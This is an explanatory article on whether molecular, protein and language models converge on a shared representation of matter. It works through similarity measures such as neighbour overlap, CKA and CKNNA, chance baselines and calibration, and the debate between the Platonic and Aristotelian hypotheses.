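# Do scientific AI models converge on one representation of matter? Evidence from molecular, protein and language models

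## What the models read and what they are said to share

Scientific foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of molecules, materials or proteins and then reused for many tasks, such as estimating the energy of a crystal or predicting what a protein does. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Since 2024, several groups have compared these lists across models, and they report that models with different designs and training data often arrange the same substances in similar ways. Some of these researchers conclude that the models are approaching one common description of matter. The strength of the evidence for this conclusion depends a good deal on what each model takes in and what it was trained to predict.

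### One molecule, four descriptions

In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text, ethanol (the alcohol in drinks) is CCO, which means two carbons and an oxygen in a row. SMILES leaves out the six hydrogens here because chemists can infer them. A bond graph is a network that holds the same information, with a node for each atom and an edge for each bond. A coordinate file lists the element and the x, y and z position of each of the nine atoms. The English word "ethanol" names the substance without describing its atoms or bonds.

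Chemical language models read SMILES strings. Graph neural networks read bond graphs and pass information between atoms along the bonds. Interatomic potentials read coordinates, and general language models read the molecule's name, along with any other text. These four descriptions overlap but are not equivalent. For ethanol, the SMILES string CCO and the bond graph both specify which atoms are bonded, but not how the molecule is bent and twisted at a given moment. The coordinates give one particular shape without listing the bonds. The name is useful only to a model that has encountered it in training, but that training may also have included other facts about ethanol, such as that it burns and that people drink it.

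A protein is a chain of amino acids, commonly described by its sequence or its structure. The sequence is a string with one letter for each amino acid. The structure gives the positions of the atoms once the chain has folded. Protein language models read the sequence, while another group of models reads the structure.

### From an input to an embedding

An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers that a model computes for one input. Researchers run the input through the network and save the numbers from the last hidden layer. The final step, the readout, would otherwise turn these numbers into a prediction, such as an energy.

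An interatomic potential keeps a separate list of numbers for every atom, so ethanol yields nine lists, h₁ to h₉. To represent the whole molecule, researchers usually average the lists entry by entry: e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₉) / 9. The result has the same length for a molecule of nine atoms as for one of 350, so the two can be compared, but it no longer shows which atom contributed what.

Each number in a model's representation means little outside that model. The seventeenth number in one network's list has no counterpart in another's, and the lists often differ in length. Researchers therefore compare the relations between inputs, such as whether two models both place ethanol close to methanol and far from benzene. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this as "measuring the similarity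 of similarities". This literature calls the degree of similarity "alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI to human values. Several scores measure it, and they sometimes give different results.

### Four families of models

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each of them. A program can use the forces to move every atom a small step, then recompute them and repeat, to simulate how a material melts or how two molecules react. Most of the energies and forces used for training come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation that works with the density of the electrons, because the exact equations are intractable for all but tiny systems. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, explain that DFT handles very different kinds of chemistry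 with a reasonable amount of computation, but that the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Doubling the system takes about eight times as much computation, so DFT is routinely used only for systems of up to a few hundred atoms. A trained potential approximates DFT's results with a small fraction of the computation.

The model imitates a particular version of DFT. Versions differ in how they approximate the interaction between electrons and in many smaller settings. *UMA* (2025), which introduces a family of potentials of that name, describes this variety as an obstacle to training one model on many datasets. Even similar versions give different results. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) compared its settings with those of the Materials Project, an older database, on 423 compounds.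 The computed formation energies differed by an average of 13.5 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. This difference is not negligible, since the best model in the same paper misjudged a related measure of stability by 18 meV per atom.

String-based chemistry models need no energy data. MoLFormer and ChemBERTa learn from SMILES strings in public databases such as PubChem, mostly by predicting hidden symbols. ChemGPT predicts the next symbol in SELFIES, a related notation in which every string spells a valid molecule. A molecule can have several correct SMILES strings (CCO and OCC are both ethanol), so careful researchers convert each string to a standard form before making comparisons.

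Protein language models do the same with amino acids. The ESM2 models, for instance, fill in hidden letters in a large collection of protein sequences. Structure models such as ProteinMPNN and ESM-IF1 take the shape of a protein's backbone and predict a sequence that would fold into it. ESM3 and ProstT5 accept either a sequence or a structure, so one network can produce an embedding for each.

General language models learn from text of every kind, and whatever they encode about molecules comes from papers, databases and web pages. A researcher can enter a molecule as a name, a SMILES string or a table of coordinates written out as text.

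### The hypothesis and its first evidence

The idea that such different systems might share a representation comes from work on pictures and text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different objectives, data and data types are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Such a model represents the joint probability of the events in the world that produce the data people record. The name compares the networks to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of the things outside. The shadows stand for data such as photographs and sentences.

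The team had two main pieces of evidence. They first grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 benchmark tasks each could solve. For each of 1,000 photographs, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in every model's embedding space and counted how many each pair of models shared. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and counted shared neighbours again. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

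The trend was clear, but the scores were low. The highest was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who has advised three of the four researchers, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that larger networks can score higher for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, agreement on the overall geometry largely stopped growing with scale, but agreement on which inputs are neighbours persisted.

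It was not obvious that the hypothesis would extend to chemistry. Huh and colleagues restricted their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and they gave protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow task. They wrote that a shortcut with little connection to reality may work just as well for a narrow task. An interatomic potential, which predicts energies and forces, seems similarly narrow.

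### The test on matter

On the other hand, molecules, crystals and proteins all obey the same physical laws, so models of them arguably have a common subject in a stricter sense than a photograph and its caption do. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) starts from this argument and is the broadest comparison of scientific models so far. The four researchers, all at MIT, sampled 50,000 structures from each dataset and ran them through the models that could take them. They saved the last hidden layer, averaged over atoms where necessary, and compared the models pair by pair with four measures.

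The study's count of 59 models consists of 34 interatomic potentials, eleven protein entries, nine language-model entries, four chemistry models listed as string models, and a random baseline. Many of the potentials differ from one another only in size or training data. The nine language-model entries are three openly available models from 2025 (a distilled DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 30B and GPT OSS 20B), each with three kinds of prompt. Two kinds contained a SMILES string and the third a printout of atomic positions, but none included the molecule's English name. The team took the embedding before the model generated any text. No model received a bond graph, although the abstract mentions graphs. The closest is Geom2Vec, a graph network that works on molecular geometry, which the team lists among the string models.

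The five datasets differ widely in what they hold:

- QM9, from Ramakrishnan, Dral and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum chemistry structures and properties of 134 kilo molecules*, has about 134,000 stable organic molecules with at most nine atoms besides hydrogen.
- OMol25 has more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecular systems of up to 350 atoms and 83 elements, including fragments of proteins, metal complexes and battery electrolytes.
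- OMat24 has 118 million inorganic structures, many of them deliberately distorted away from their resting shape.
- sAlex is a varied selection from Alexandria, a database of inorganic materials at or near their resting shape.
- RCSB, the Protein Data Bank, has more than 200,000 structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, which experimenters determined with X-rays, magnetic resonance or electron microscopes.

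Comparisons across input formats rely mostly on QM9, because it supplies each molecule both as a string and as coordinates. OMat24 serves as familiar data for the potentials, since most of them had trained on it or on similar crystals, and OMol25 serves as unfamiliar data. Only the Protein Data Bank is based on experimental measurements. The structures in the other four datasets went through density functional theory (DFT) calculations. OMat24 took its starting structures from Alexandria, so the two materials datasets are related.

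The team's wording became firmer as the project grew. A short workshop version on 49 models, also titled *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, reported modest alignment across input formats for molecules and materials, and "some hint" of a common optimum. The full paper calls the representations highly aligned and says the results suggest that the models learn a common representation of physical reality.

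### Four claims

That last step passes over some distance. Writing on this subject tends to run together four claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

Two models are aligned if they organise the same inputs in similar ways. A sound similarity score on a suitable set of inputs is enough to show this. Convergence means that alignment grows as models get better or larger, so the evidence has to cover a range of models, ranked by something other than their similarity to each other. Models can be aligned without converging. For example, models trained on the same database might all resemble each other equally, however good or bad they are.

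A single endpoint would mean that the growing similarity between models leads to one shared representation. Rising scores are compatible with this but do not establish it, because models could become more alike within a few groups while the groups remain different from one another. The fourth claim, correspondence to reality, is that the endpoint mirrors the world itself. Huh and colleagues distinguish these last two claims. They borrow the phrase "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all good networks represent the world in the same way, and their hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes this addition with one hidden source X behind all observations. In this framework, each kind of data arises when some process gᵢ acts on X, and learning amounts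 to inverting gᵢ.

One can accept the earlier claims without taking the Platonic step. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends alignment across kinds of data as a general fact about embeddings but calls the Platonic step unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the kind of similarity scores used so far cannot establish what a representation represents. Others take the step readily. Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh of Imperial College London mapped seven interatomic potentials into one shared space, which is evidence of alignment. Kakar's article *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* quotes Walsh as saying, "We are advancing the materials models toward Plato's 'ideal' reality."

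The fourth claim could fail for interatomic potentials even if the other three held. Every DFT calculation in OMat24 starts with the atoms' magnetic moments pointing the same way. In some compounds neighbouring moments actually point in opposite directions, and the calculation may never reach that arrangement. Barroso-Luque and colleagues warn that models trained on these data typically predict energies for the parallel arrangement instead of the true one. As such models improved, they could come to agree perfectly on the wrong state for those compounds.

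## How the likeness of two embedding spaces is measured

Two embeddings often cannot be compared entry by entry because they differ in length. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2026) examines four potentials whose last layers produce 128, 144, 240 and 512 numbers per atom.

Even if two models' embeddings had the same length, comparing them entry by entry would not help much, because the models could have learned exactly the same thing and still differ in every entry. Suppose a model predicts an energy as a weighted sum of the entries in its embedding, w · e. Applying a rotation R to the weights and to every embedding gives the prediction (Rw) · (Re), which still equals w · e even though the embeddings have changed. Training corrects a model only through its predictions, so it does little to favor one set of coordinates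 over a rotated copy.

A rotation does preserve the distances and angles between embeddings, and this is why researchers compare relations among inputs. Huh and colleagues describe a model f by its kernel, a table with one row and one column for each input:

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two embeddings. For n inputs the table has n × n entries, however long the embeddings are, so the tables of any two models have the same shape. The models can also take different input formats. A potential can receive the coordinates of molecule i and a language model its SMILES string, as long as row i stands for the same molecule in both tables. Alignment is the similarity of the two tables, and the scores differ in which discrepancies between the tables they count.

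### Counting shared neighbours

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the simplest of these scores. Let F(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in one model's space, and G(i) the k closest in the other's. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |F(i) ∩ G(i)| / k

Take three alcohols (methanol, ethanol and hexanol) and three amines (methylamine, pentylamine and hexylamine). Alcohols carry an oxygen–hydrogen group and amines carry a nitrogen group. The molecules have 1, 2 and 6 carbon atoms in the first family and 1, 5 and 6 in the second. Model A places molecules with the same functional group close together and ignores size. Model B places them by their number of carbon atoms and ignores the functional group. With k = 2, the lists are:

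| Molecule | Two nearest in model A | Two nearest in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | ethanol, hexanol | methylamine, ethanol | 1 |
| Ethanol | methanol, hexanol | methanol, methylamine | 1 |
| Hexanol | methanol, ethanol | pentylamine, hexylamine | 0 |
| Methylamine | pentylamine, hexylamine | methanol, ethanol | 0 |
| Pentylamine | methylamine, hexylamine | hexanol, hexylamine | 1 |
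| Hexylamine | methylamine, pentylamine | hexanol, pentylamine | 1 |

The lists share 4 of 12 places, so the overlap is 0.33. All four matches come from two pairs, methanol with ethanol and pentylamine with hexylamine, which are alike in both size and functional group. Two unrelated models would average 0.40 on a set this small, so a score of 0.33 is not evidence of agreement.

The overlap depends only on which inputs are in each list, not on their order or distance. Stretching a model's space unevenly would not change the score as long as each input kept the same k neighbours. The score also depends heavily on k. With k = 5 in this example, every list would contain all the other molecules, so any two models would score 1. In Huh and colleagues' tests, each list contained ten neighbours, about one per cent of the inputs.

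### From all pairs to neighbouring pairs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table. First subtract the average embedding from every embedding, separately for each model, and compute the inner products again. Call the resulting tables K̄ and L̄. CKA multiplies them cell by cell, adds up the products and divides by the size of the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ² )

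CKA works much like a correlation coefficient. The score is high when pairs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other, and it is 1 when the centred tables are proportional. Gröger and colleagues note that rotating a space or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change CKA, but stretching it along one axis does. Another version replaces the inner product with a Gaussian function of distance, exp(−d²/2σ²). The smaller the width σ, the closer two inputs must be to contribute to the score.

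CKA gives weight to every pair of items, and most pairs in a varied dataset are barely related. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models that take the same kind of data. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This argument is reasonable for pictures and captions but seems less secure for matter, because a potential has to predict energies for both table salt and benzene with one set of weights, and how it places the two relative to each other may be part of what it has learned.

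Their alternative, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), keeps the products but drops most of the pairs. Let α(i, j) be 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then:

Align(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √( Align(K, K) × Align(L, L) )

In Align(K, K) both neighbour lists come from the same model, so the sum runs over all of that model's neighbours. If k is large enough to include every input, CKNNA becomes CKA. If every product K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ is 1, so that all neighbours count equally, the formula reduces to the mutual overlap. CKNNA is therefore a weighted count of shared neighbours, and inputs outside the shared lists add nothing to its numerator.

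Edamadaka and colleagues rely mainly on CKNNA, with k = 25 and 50,000 structures. Each structure's list of neighbours therefore covers 0.05 per cent of the sample, compared with one per cent in the work on pictures. To check whether this choice drives their results, they varied k from 2 to 2,500 on the sAlex crystals. The scores rose steadily with k, but the ranking of model pairs stayed almost the same, and they conclude that their findings also apply on a global scale. The check shows that the ranking holds for wider neighbourhoods, but because 2,500 is still only five per cent of the sample, it does not show that the ranking holds for the whole space.

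Implementations of CKNNA also differ. Huh and colleagues centre the table and then discard the pairs that are not neighbours, while Gröger and colleagues discard those pairs before centring. CKNNA values from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers use the same k, number of inputs and order of steps.

### Local and global agreement

The overlap and CKNNA are local scores, since they look only at each input's surroundings. CKA is global. So is distance correlation, which Edamadaka and colleagues use as a check on CKNNA. It starts from the distance aᵢⱼ between inputs i and j in one model and the distance bᵢⱼ in the other. Each distance is then centred by subtracting the average of its row and the average of its column and adding back the overall average:

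Aᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − āᵢ − āⱼ + ā

The same step turns bᵢⱼ into Bᵢⱼ, and the score is:

dCor = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ² )

Some software reports the square root of this ratio, which gives higher values. The score reaches 1 only if the centred distances are proportional. This is a stricter condition than the one Edamadaka and colleagues describe, in which a score near 1 means that one embedding is a monotonic function of the other. Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging a space does not change the score. Because the score pools all pairs, the arrangement of close neighbours has little effect on it when the distances between groups are large.

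Local agreement between two models can be much higher than global agreement. Suppose two models each place six molecules on a line: two alcohols, two acids and two hydrocarbons. The first model places the alcohols at positions 0 and 1, the acids at 10 and 11, and the hydrocarbons at 100 and 101. The second swaps the acids and the hydrocarbons. In both models, every molecule's nearest neighbour is the other molecule of its type, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. The distance correlation is only 0.29 (0.54 with the square root), because the acids are closer to the alcohols in the first model and to the hydrocarbons in the second. With k = 2 the overlap drops to 0.5, because each molecule's second neighbour is of a different type in each model.

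Two models can also have a high distance correlation but share hardly any nearest neighbours. For example, if both place a thousand salts far away from a thousand alcohols but arrange the substances inside each group in unrelated ways, the distance correlation is close to 1 because the gap between the groups dominates the distances. Gröger and colleagues point out that matching the full geometry guarantees matching neighbourhoods, but matching neighbourhoods does not guarantee matching geometry. That is correct for an exact match. For the imperfect scores that real models obtain, neither kind of agreement ensures the other, so both are worth reporting.

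Models may agree locally on which inputs are neighbours, or also on how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues tested the two separately for language and vision models. The mutual overlap between neighbour sets stayed above chance as they varied the number of neighbours, k, from 10 to 100. They then used CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel (σ = 0.1), which responds to exact distances between close inputs. The raw scores were near 1, but for most model pairs they were no higher than expected by chance. The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between them. The Aristotelian representation hypothesis, the weaker claim they proposed in place of the Platonic one, therefore covers only which inputs are neighbours.

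### Scores with a direction

The scores described so far are symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. They therefore cannot show when one model captures everything the other does and more.

Information imbalance is directional. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in model f. Then look up how that neighbour ranks in model g, where rank 1 means that it is the nearest there as well. Average these ranks over all n inputs and rescale:

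Δ(f→g) ≈ (2/n) × (average rank in g of the nearest neighbour in f)

If the same neighbour always ranks first in g, the result is 2/n, which is close to 0 for a large sample. If nearness in f does not predict nearness in g, the average rank is about n/2 and the result is about 1. Lower values therefore mean better prediction, the reverse of the other scores, and 0 means full prediction. Edamadaka and colleagues give the exact definition as a limit, Δ(f→g) = 2 lim ⟨c_g | c_f = ε⟩ as ε goes to 0. Here c is an input's rank divided by n, and the brackets denote an average over pairs that are extremely close in f.

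Suppose 1,000 molecules belong to ten chemical families of 100, and that family and size are unrelated. A size-only model puts all the molecules in one line from small to large. A detailed model sets the families far apart and sorts each by size. A molecule's nearest neighbour in the detailed model belongs to the same family and has nearly the same size, so about ten molecules are as close or closer in the size-only model. The imbalance from the detailed model to the size-only model is then roughly 2 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.02.

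In the other direction, the molecule closest in size belongs to a different family nine times out of ten. In those cases the detailed model places the other 99 members of the molecule's own family nearer, so the average rank is about 495 and the imbalance is 0.99. One value near 0 and one near 1 indicate containment, meaning that the detailed model holds the information in the size-only model but not the reverse. If both models had recorded family and size in the same way, both values would have been 0.002. The mutual overlap with k = 10 would be only about 0.1 for the two models, and it would not show that one contains the other.

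Values near 1 in both directions mean that the models record unrelated information, and values around 0.5 mean that they share part of it. Low values in both directions show that the models record the same information, but not how much. Two models that recorded only the size of a molecule would score as nearly identical. Edamadaka and colleagues also calculate the measure with larger neighbourhoods, of 50 to 500 inputs, and find that the imbalance grows with neighbourhood size.

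Feature reconstruction error takes a different approach and asks how well one can compute one model's embeddings from the other's. Chorna and colleagues adopt it from earlier work by Goscinski and colleagues. They apply it to the embeddings of single atoms in their surroundings, without averaging over the structure. Let X be the table of embeddings from one model, with one row per atom, and Y the table from the other. They centre both and scale each so that its total variance is 1. On a training set they then find the matrix P that makes ‖Y − XP‖² as small as possible, with a small penalty that keeps the fit stable. The global error is what remains on m atoms that the fit has not seen:

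GFRE(X→Y) = √( ‖Y − XP‖² / m )

The test set in the main comparison has 1,000 atoms, out of more than 258,000. An error of 0 means a linear map recovers Y completely. Because of the scaling, guessing the average embedding every time would give an error of about 1, and the error can exceed 1 when the fit fails.

A single linear map fails if the relation between the two spaces is curved. The local error (LFRE) handles this with a separate map for each test atom. For atom i, take its k nearest training atoms in X, subtract their averages x̄ and ȳ from the two sets of embeddings, and fit a matrix Pᵢ to these neighbours alone. The prediction and the error are:

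ŷᵢ = ȳ + (xᵢ − x̄) Pᵢ

LFRE(X→Y) = √( Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / m )

The local error is usually lower because a smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough region. Chorna and colleagues set k to the length of the shorter embedding. They warn that "global" here means one map for the whole dataset and "local" means many maps for small regions, and that the terms do not refer to whole structures and single atoms.

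The global error can stay low despite differences that sharply reduce the neighbour scores. Suppose that two models both encode size and polarity, but one gives size a hundred times the weight of polarity and the other does the reverse. Their neighbour lists will have little in common, and CKA will be low as well, but a linear map can reconstruct each model's embeddings almost perfectly from the other's by rescaling the two columns. A curved distortion that preserves all neighbours has the opposite effect, raising the global error while the overlap stays at 1. The error also depends on how much variance a feature has. If the target model encodes a property in a direction that makes up one per cent of its variance, the error can be as low as 0.1 even when the source model lacks that property entirely, however much it matters to chemists.

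Edamadaka and colleagues call potentials highly aligned, while Chorna and colleagues find that potentials encode chemistry in significantly distinct ways. These findings do not contradict each other outright, because they rest on different measures, models and data.

### Intrinsic dimension

Edamadaka and colleagues count intrinsic dimension as one of their four measures of alignment, but unlike the other three, it describes a single embedding space. A model may produce 512 numbers per atom, yet those numbers may vary together so closely that a few variables are enough to locate every embedding. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many variables are needed.

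The TwoNN method estimates it from each embedding's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to them, and μ = r₂ / r₁. If the embeddings fill a d-dimensional surface fairly evenly, the share of embeddings with a ratio below μ is P(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ. Solving for d gives:

d = −ln(1 − P(μ)) / ln μ

To estimate d, one sorts the observed ratios, plots −ln(1 − P) against ln μ and takes the slope. This works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. The median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is 2 on a line, but only about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Edamadaka and colleagues also tried a maximum-likelihood method that uses more neighbours, and the two methods agreed closely.

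They report that different models have similar intrinsic dimensions on the same dataset, and they interpret this as a statistical convergence in complexity. That interpretation is fair, but the result adds little to the case for a shared representation. A model that arranges molecules by size alone and a model that arranges them by polarity alone both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet if size and polarity are unrelated, the two models share no more neighbours than expected by chance. A large difference in intrinsic dimension, however, would count against two spaces having the same content.

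### Use and meaning

All of these measures use only the saved embeddings, not the readout, so they don't show whether the models use the relations they share. Chorna and colleagues note that the training target constrains the last layer only weakly. In principle, a potential could store the energy in one entry of its embedding and fill the others with unrelated facts about the structure. Two such potentials might score high because of entries that their readouts barely use, or score low even though they treat the energy identically.

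Model stitching comes closer to testing how networks use their embeddings. It passes the output of one network's early layers through a simple learned map (linear plus a shift) and into the later layers of another network. If the combined network still performs well, the later layers can use the first network's embeddings once the map has converted them. According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two vision networks in 2015, one trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places, and performance remained good. However, good performance after stitching doesn't show that both networks rely on the same relations when each runs on its own.

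The other open question is what the embeddings represent. Model B in the six-molecule example arranges molecules by their number of carbon atoms. For these six, the SMILES string has exactly one more character than the molecule has carbon atoms (ethanol is CCO, hexylamine CCCCCCN). A model that had learned only to measure the length of its input would therefore reproduce every distance in model B.

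## When scores rise without shared structure

Two unrelated sets of embeddings score well above 0 on many similarity measures. The average score for unrelated sets is the chance baseline. For several popular measures, this baseline grows with the size of the networks, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting the same number from every score. Gröger and colleagues trace the growth to both the width and the depth of the networks.

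### Wide embeddings

Let d be the number of entries in each embedding and n the number of inputs. CKA multiplies two centred tables of inner products cell by cell. Suppose that both models produce nothing but random numbers. On the diagonal of each table, where an input meets itself, the inner product adds up d squares and comes to about d. Elsewhere it adds up d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, and its square averages only about d. Both tables therefore have their large values in the same n cells, whatever the models have learned. Putting these values into the formula for CKA gives:

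CKA by chance ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

This is roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 inputs, random embeddings score about 0.11 if they have 128 entries and about 0.50 if they have 1,024.

Wide embeddings can also inflate the scores of models that do share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two partly related sets of random embeddings, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the embeddings get wider and the number of samples n stays fixed, even if the true value is only 0.25. They also compared vision networks from two families whose members differ only in width, using the same 1,024 pictures. The correction needed for each pair rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

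Neighbour overlap behaves differently. If two models are unrelated, each one's list for a given input is a random draw of k from the n − 1 other inputs. The lists then have k²/(n − 1) members in common on average, and dividing by k gives the baseline:

overlap by chance = k / (n − 1)

The chance baseline for neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the width d. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024, which gives a baseline of about 0.0098, so their highest score of 0.16 is about 16 times chance. The study of matter used k = 25 and n = 50,000, which gives a baseline of about 0.0005. CKNNA weights the shared neighbours by their inner products, which can only lower its average over random pairings, so its baseline is at most k/(n − 1).

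### The best of many layers

A network has an embedding at every layer, and it is hard to know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Huh and colleagues compared all pairs of layers and reported the highest score. If the models have L₁ and L₂ layers, that is the best of M = L₁ × L₂ attempts, and the best of many attempts tends to be high by luck alone. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum for unrelated models:

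expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

Here μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores fluctuate, and C is a constant. Two 2-layer models have 4 layer pairs to compare, while two 128-layer models have 16,384, which makes the second term 2.6 times as large. In a simulation with random embeddings, the highest CKA was greater at 128 layers than at 2. Deeper networks are usually also wider, so the two distortions tend to occur together.

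### Correcting by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline from the embeddings themselves. They leave one model's embeddings in order and shuffle the other's, so that a picture now stands opposite some other picture's caption. This preserves the width and internal geometry of both models and destroys only the pairing. For one pair of layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing.
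2. Shuffle the second model's embeddings and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K between 200 and 500.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the value at the 95 per cent mark as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the score, so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1: s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

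Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of large models scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The raw score rises with model size, but the calibrated score falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.14.

When the reported score is the best over all layers, the shuffled scores have to be selected the same way. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all layers of the second model, compute all the scores, keep the highest, and repeat. Their simulation confirmed that correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best score would inflate the result again.

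### What remained of the trend

They then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. The ratio d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, high enough for chance to matter a great deal. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
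|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (Gaussian) | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA (unbiased version) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both the global and the local measures. The correction therefore leaves global alignment intact but removes much of the evidence that it grows. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the abstract's phrase "largely disappears" is fair for linear CKA only with the emphasis on "largely". A comparison of video networks with the same language models gave similar results, with neighbour overlap rising only for the larger video networks.

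Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on global geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, and leave open why only the neighbourhoods should converge.

### Two replies

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the global trend. The CKA score that a pair of layers would reach by chance depends on how many directions the embeddings effectively spread over, which varies from layer to layer. When the correction is applied to the highest score across all pairs of layers, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose that a large model's best layer scores 0.40 and would reach 0.10 by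 chance, but another layer would reach 0.35 by chance. The threshold is then about 0.35, and the calibrated score is 0.08, compared with 0.33 if the correction used the best layer alone.

They tested this on four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size. When they corrected the maximum over layers, the trend fell from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. For Pythia it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, because the raw score grew much faster than the threshold. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at its end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

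This is a good reason not to treat global convergence as refuted, but it doesn't establish convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would not reverse the trend, but on LLaMA-1 it did. The two teams' results for the unbiased version of CKA also conflict. Its chance level is 0 at every layer, so the choice of layer should hardly affect its threshold. Its trend changed by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' four families, but disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' data. Some of this difference may arise because Shi and colleagues define the trend by size within a family, while Gröger and colleagues define it by capability across all pairs.

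One of Shi and colleagues' checks is a problem for both hypotheses. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in the embeddings before scaling them to unit length. With both steps, the BLOOMZ trends at mid depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend remains after correcting for chance, but at least in the BLOOMZ family, it reverses when the seemingly minor clipping step is left out.

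The other reply concerns what "local" means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale and in whether distances count. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same correction, this score generally rose with model capacity much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

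They then took distances into account by giving each shared link a weight of exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling and t sets the tolerance. At t = 0.1, a mismatch of 10 per cent cuts the weight to 0.39. At this tolerance, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. At t = 0.01, both were below 6 per cent. The drop alone is weak evidence, because any scatter in the distances would lower the scores. A more informative result is that, at both scales, the scores rose less steeply with model capacity as the tolerance shrank.

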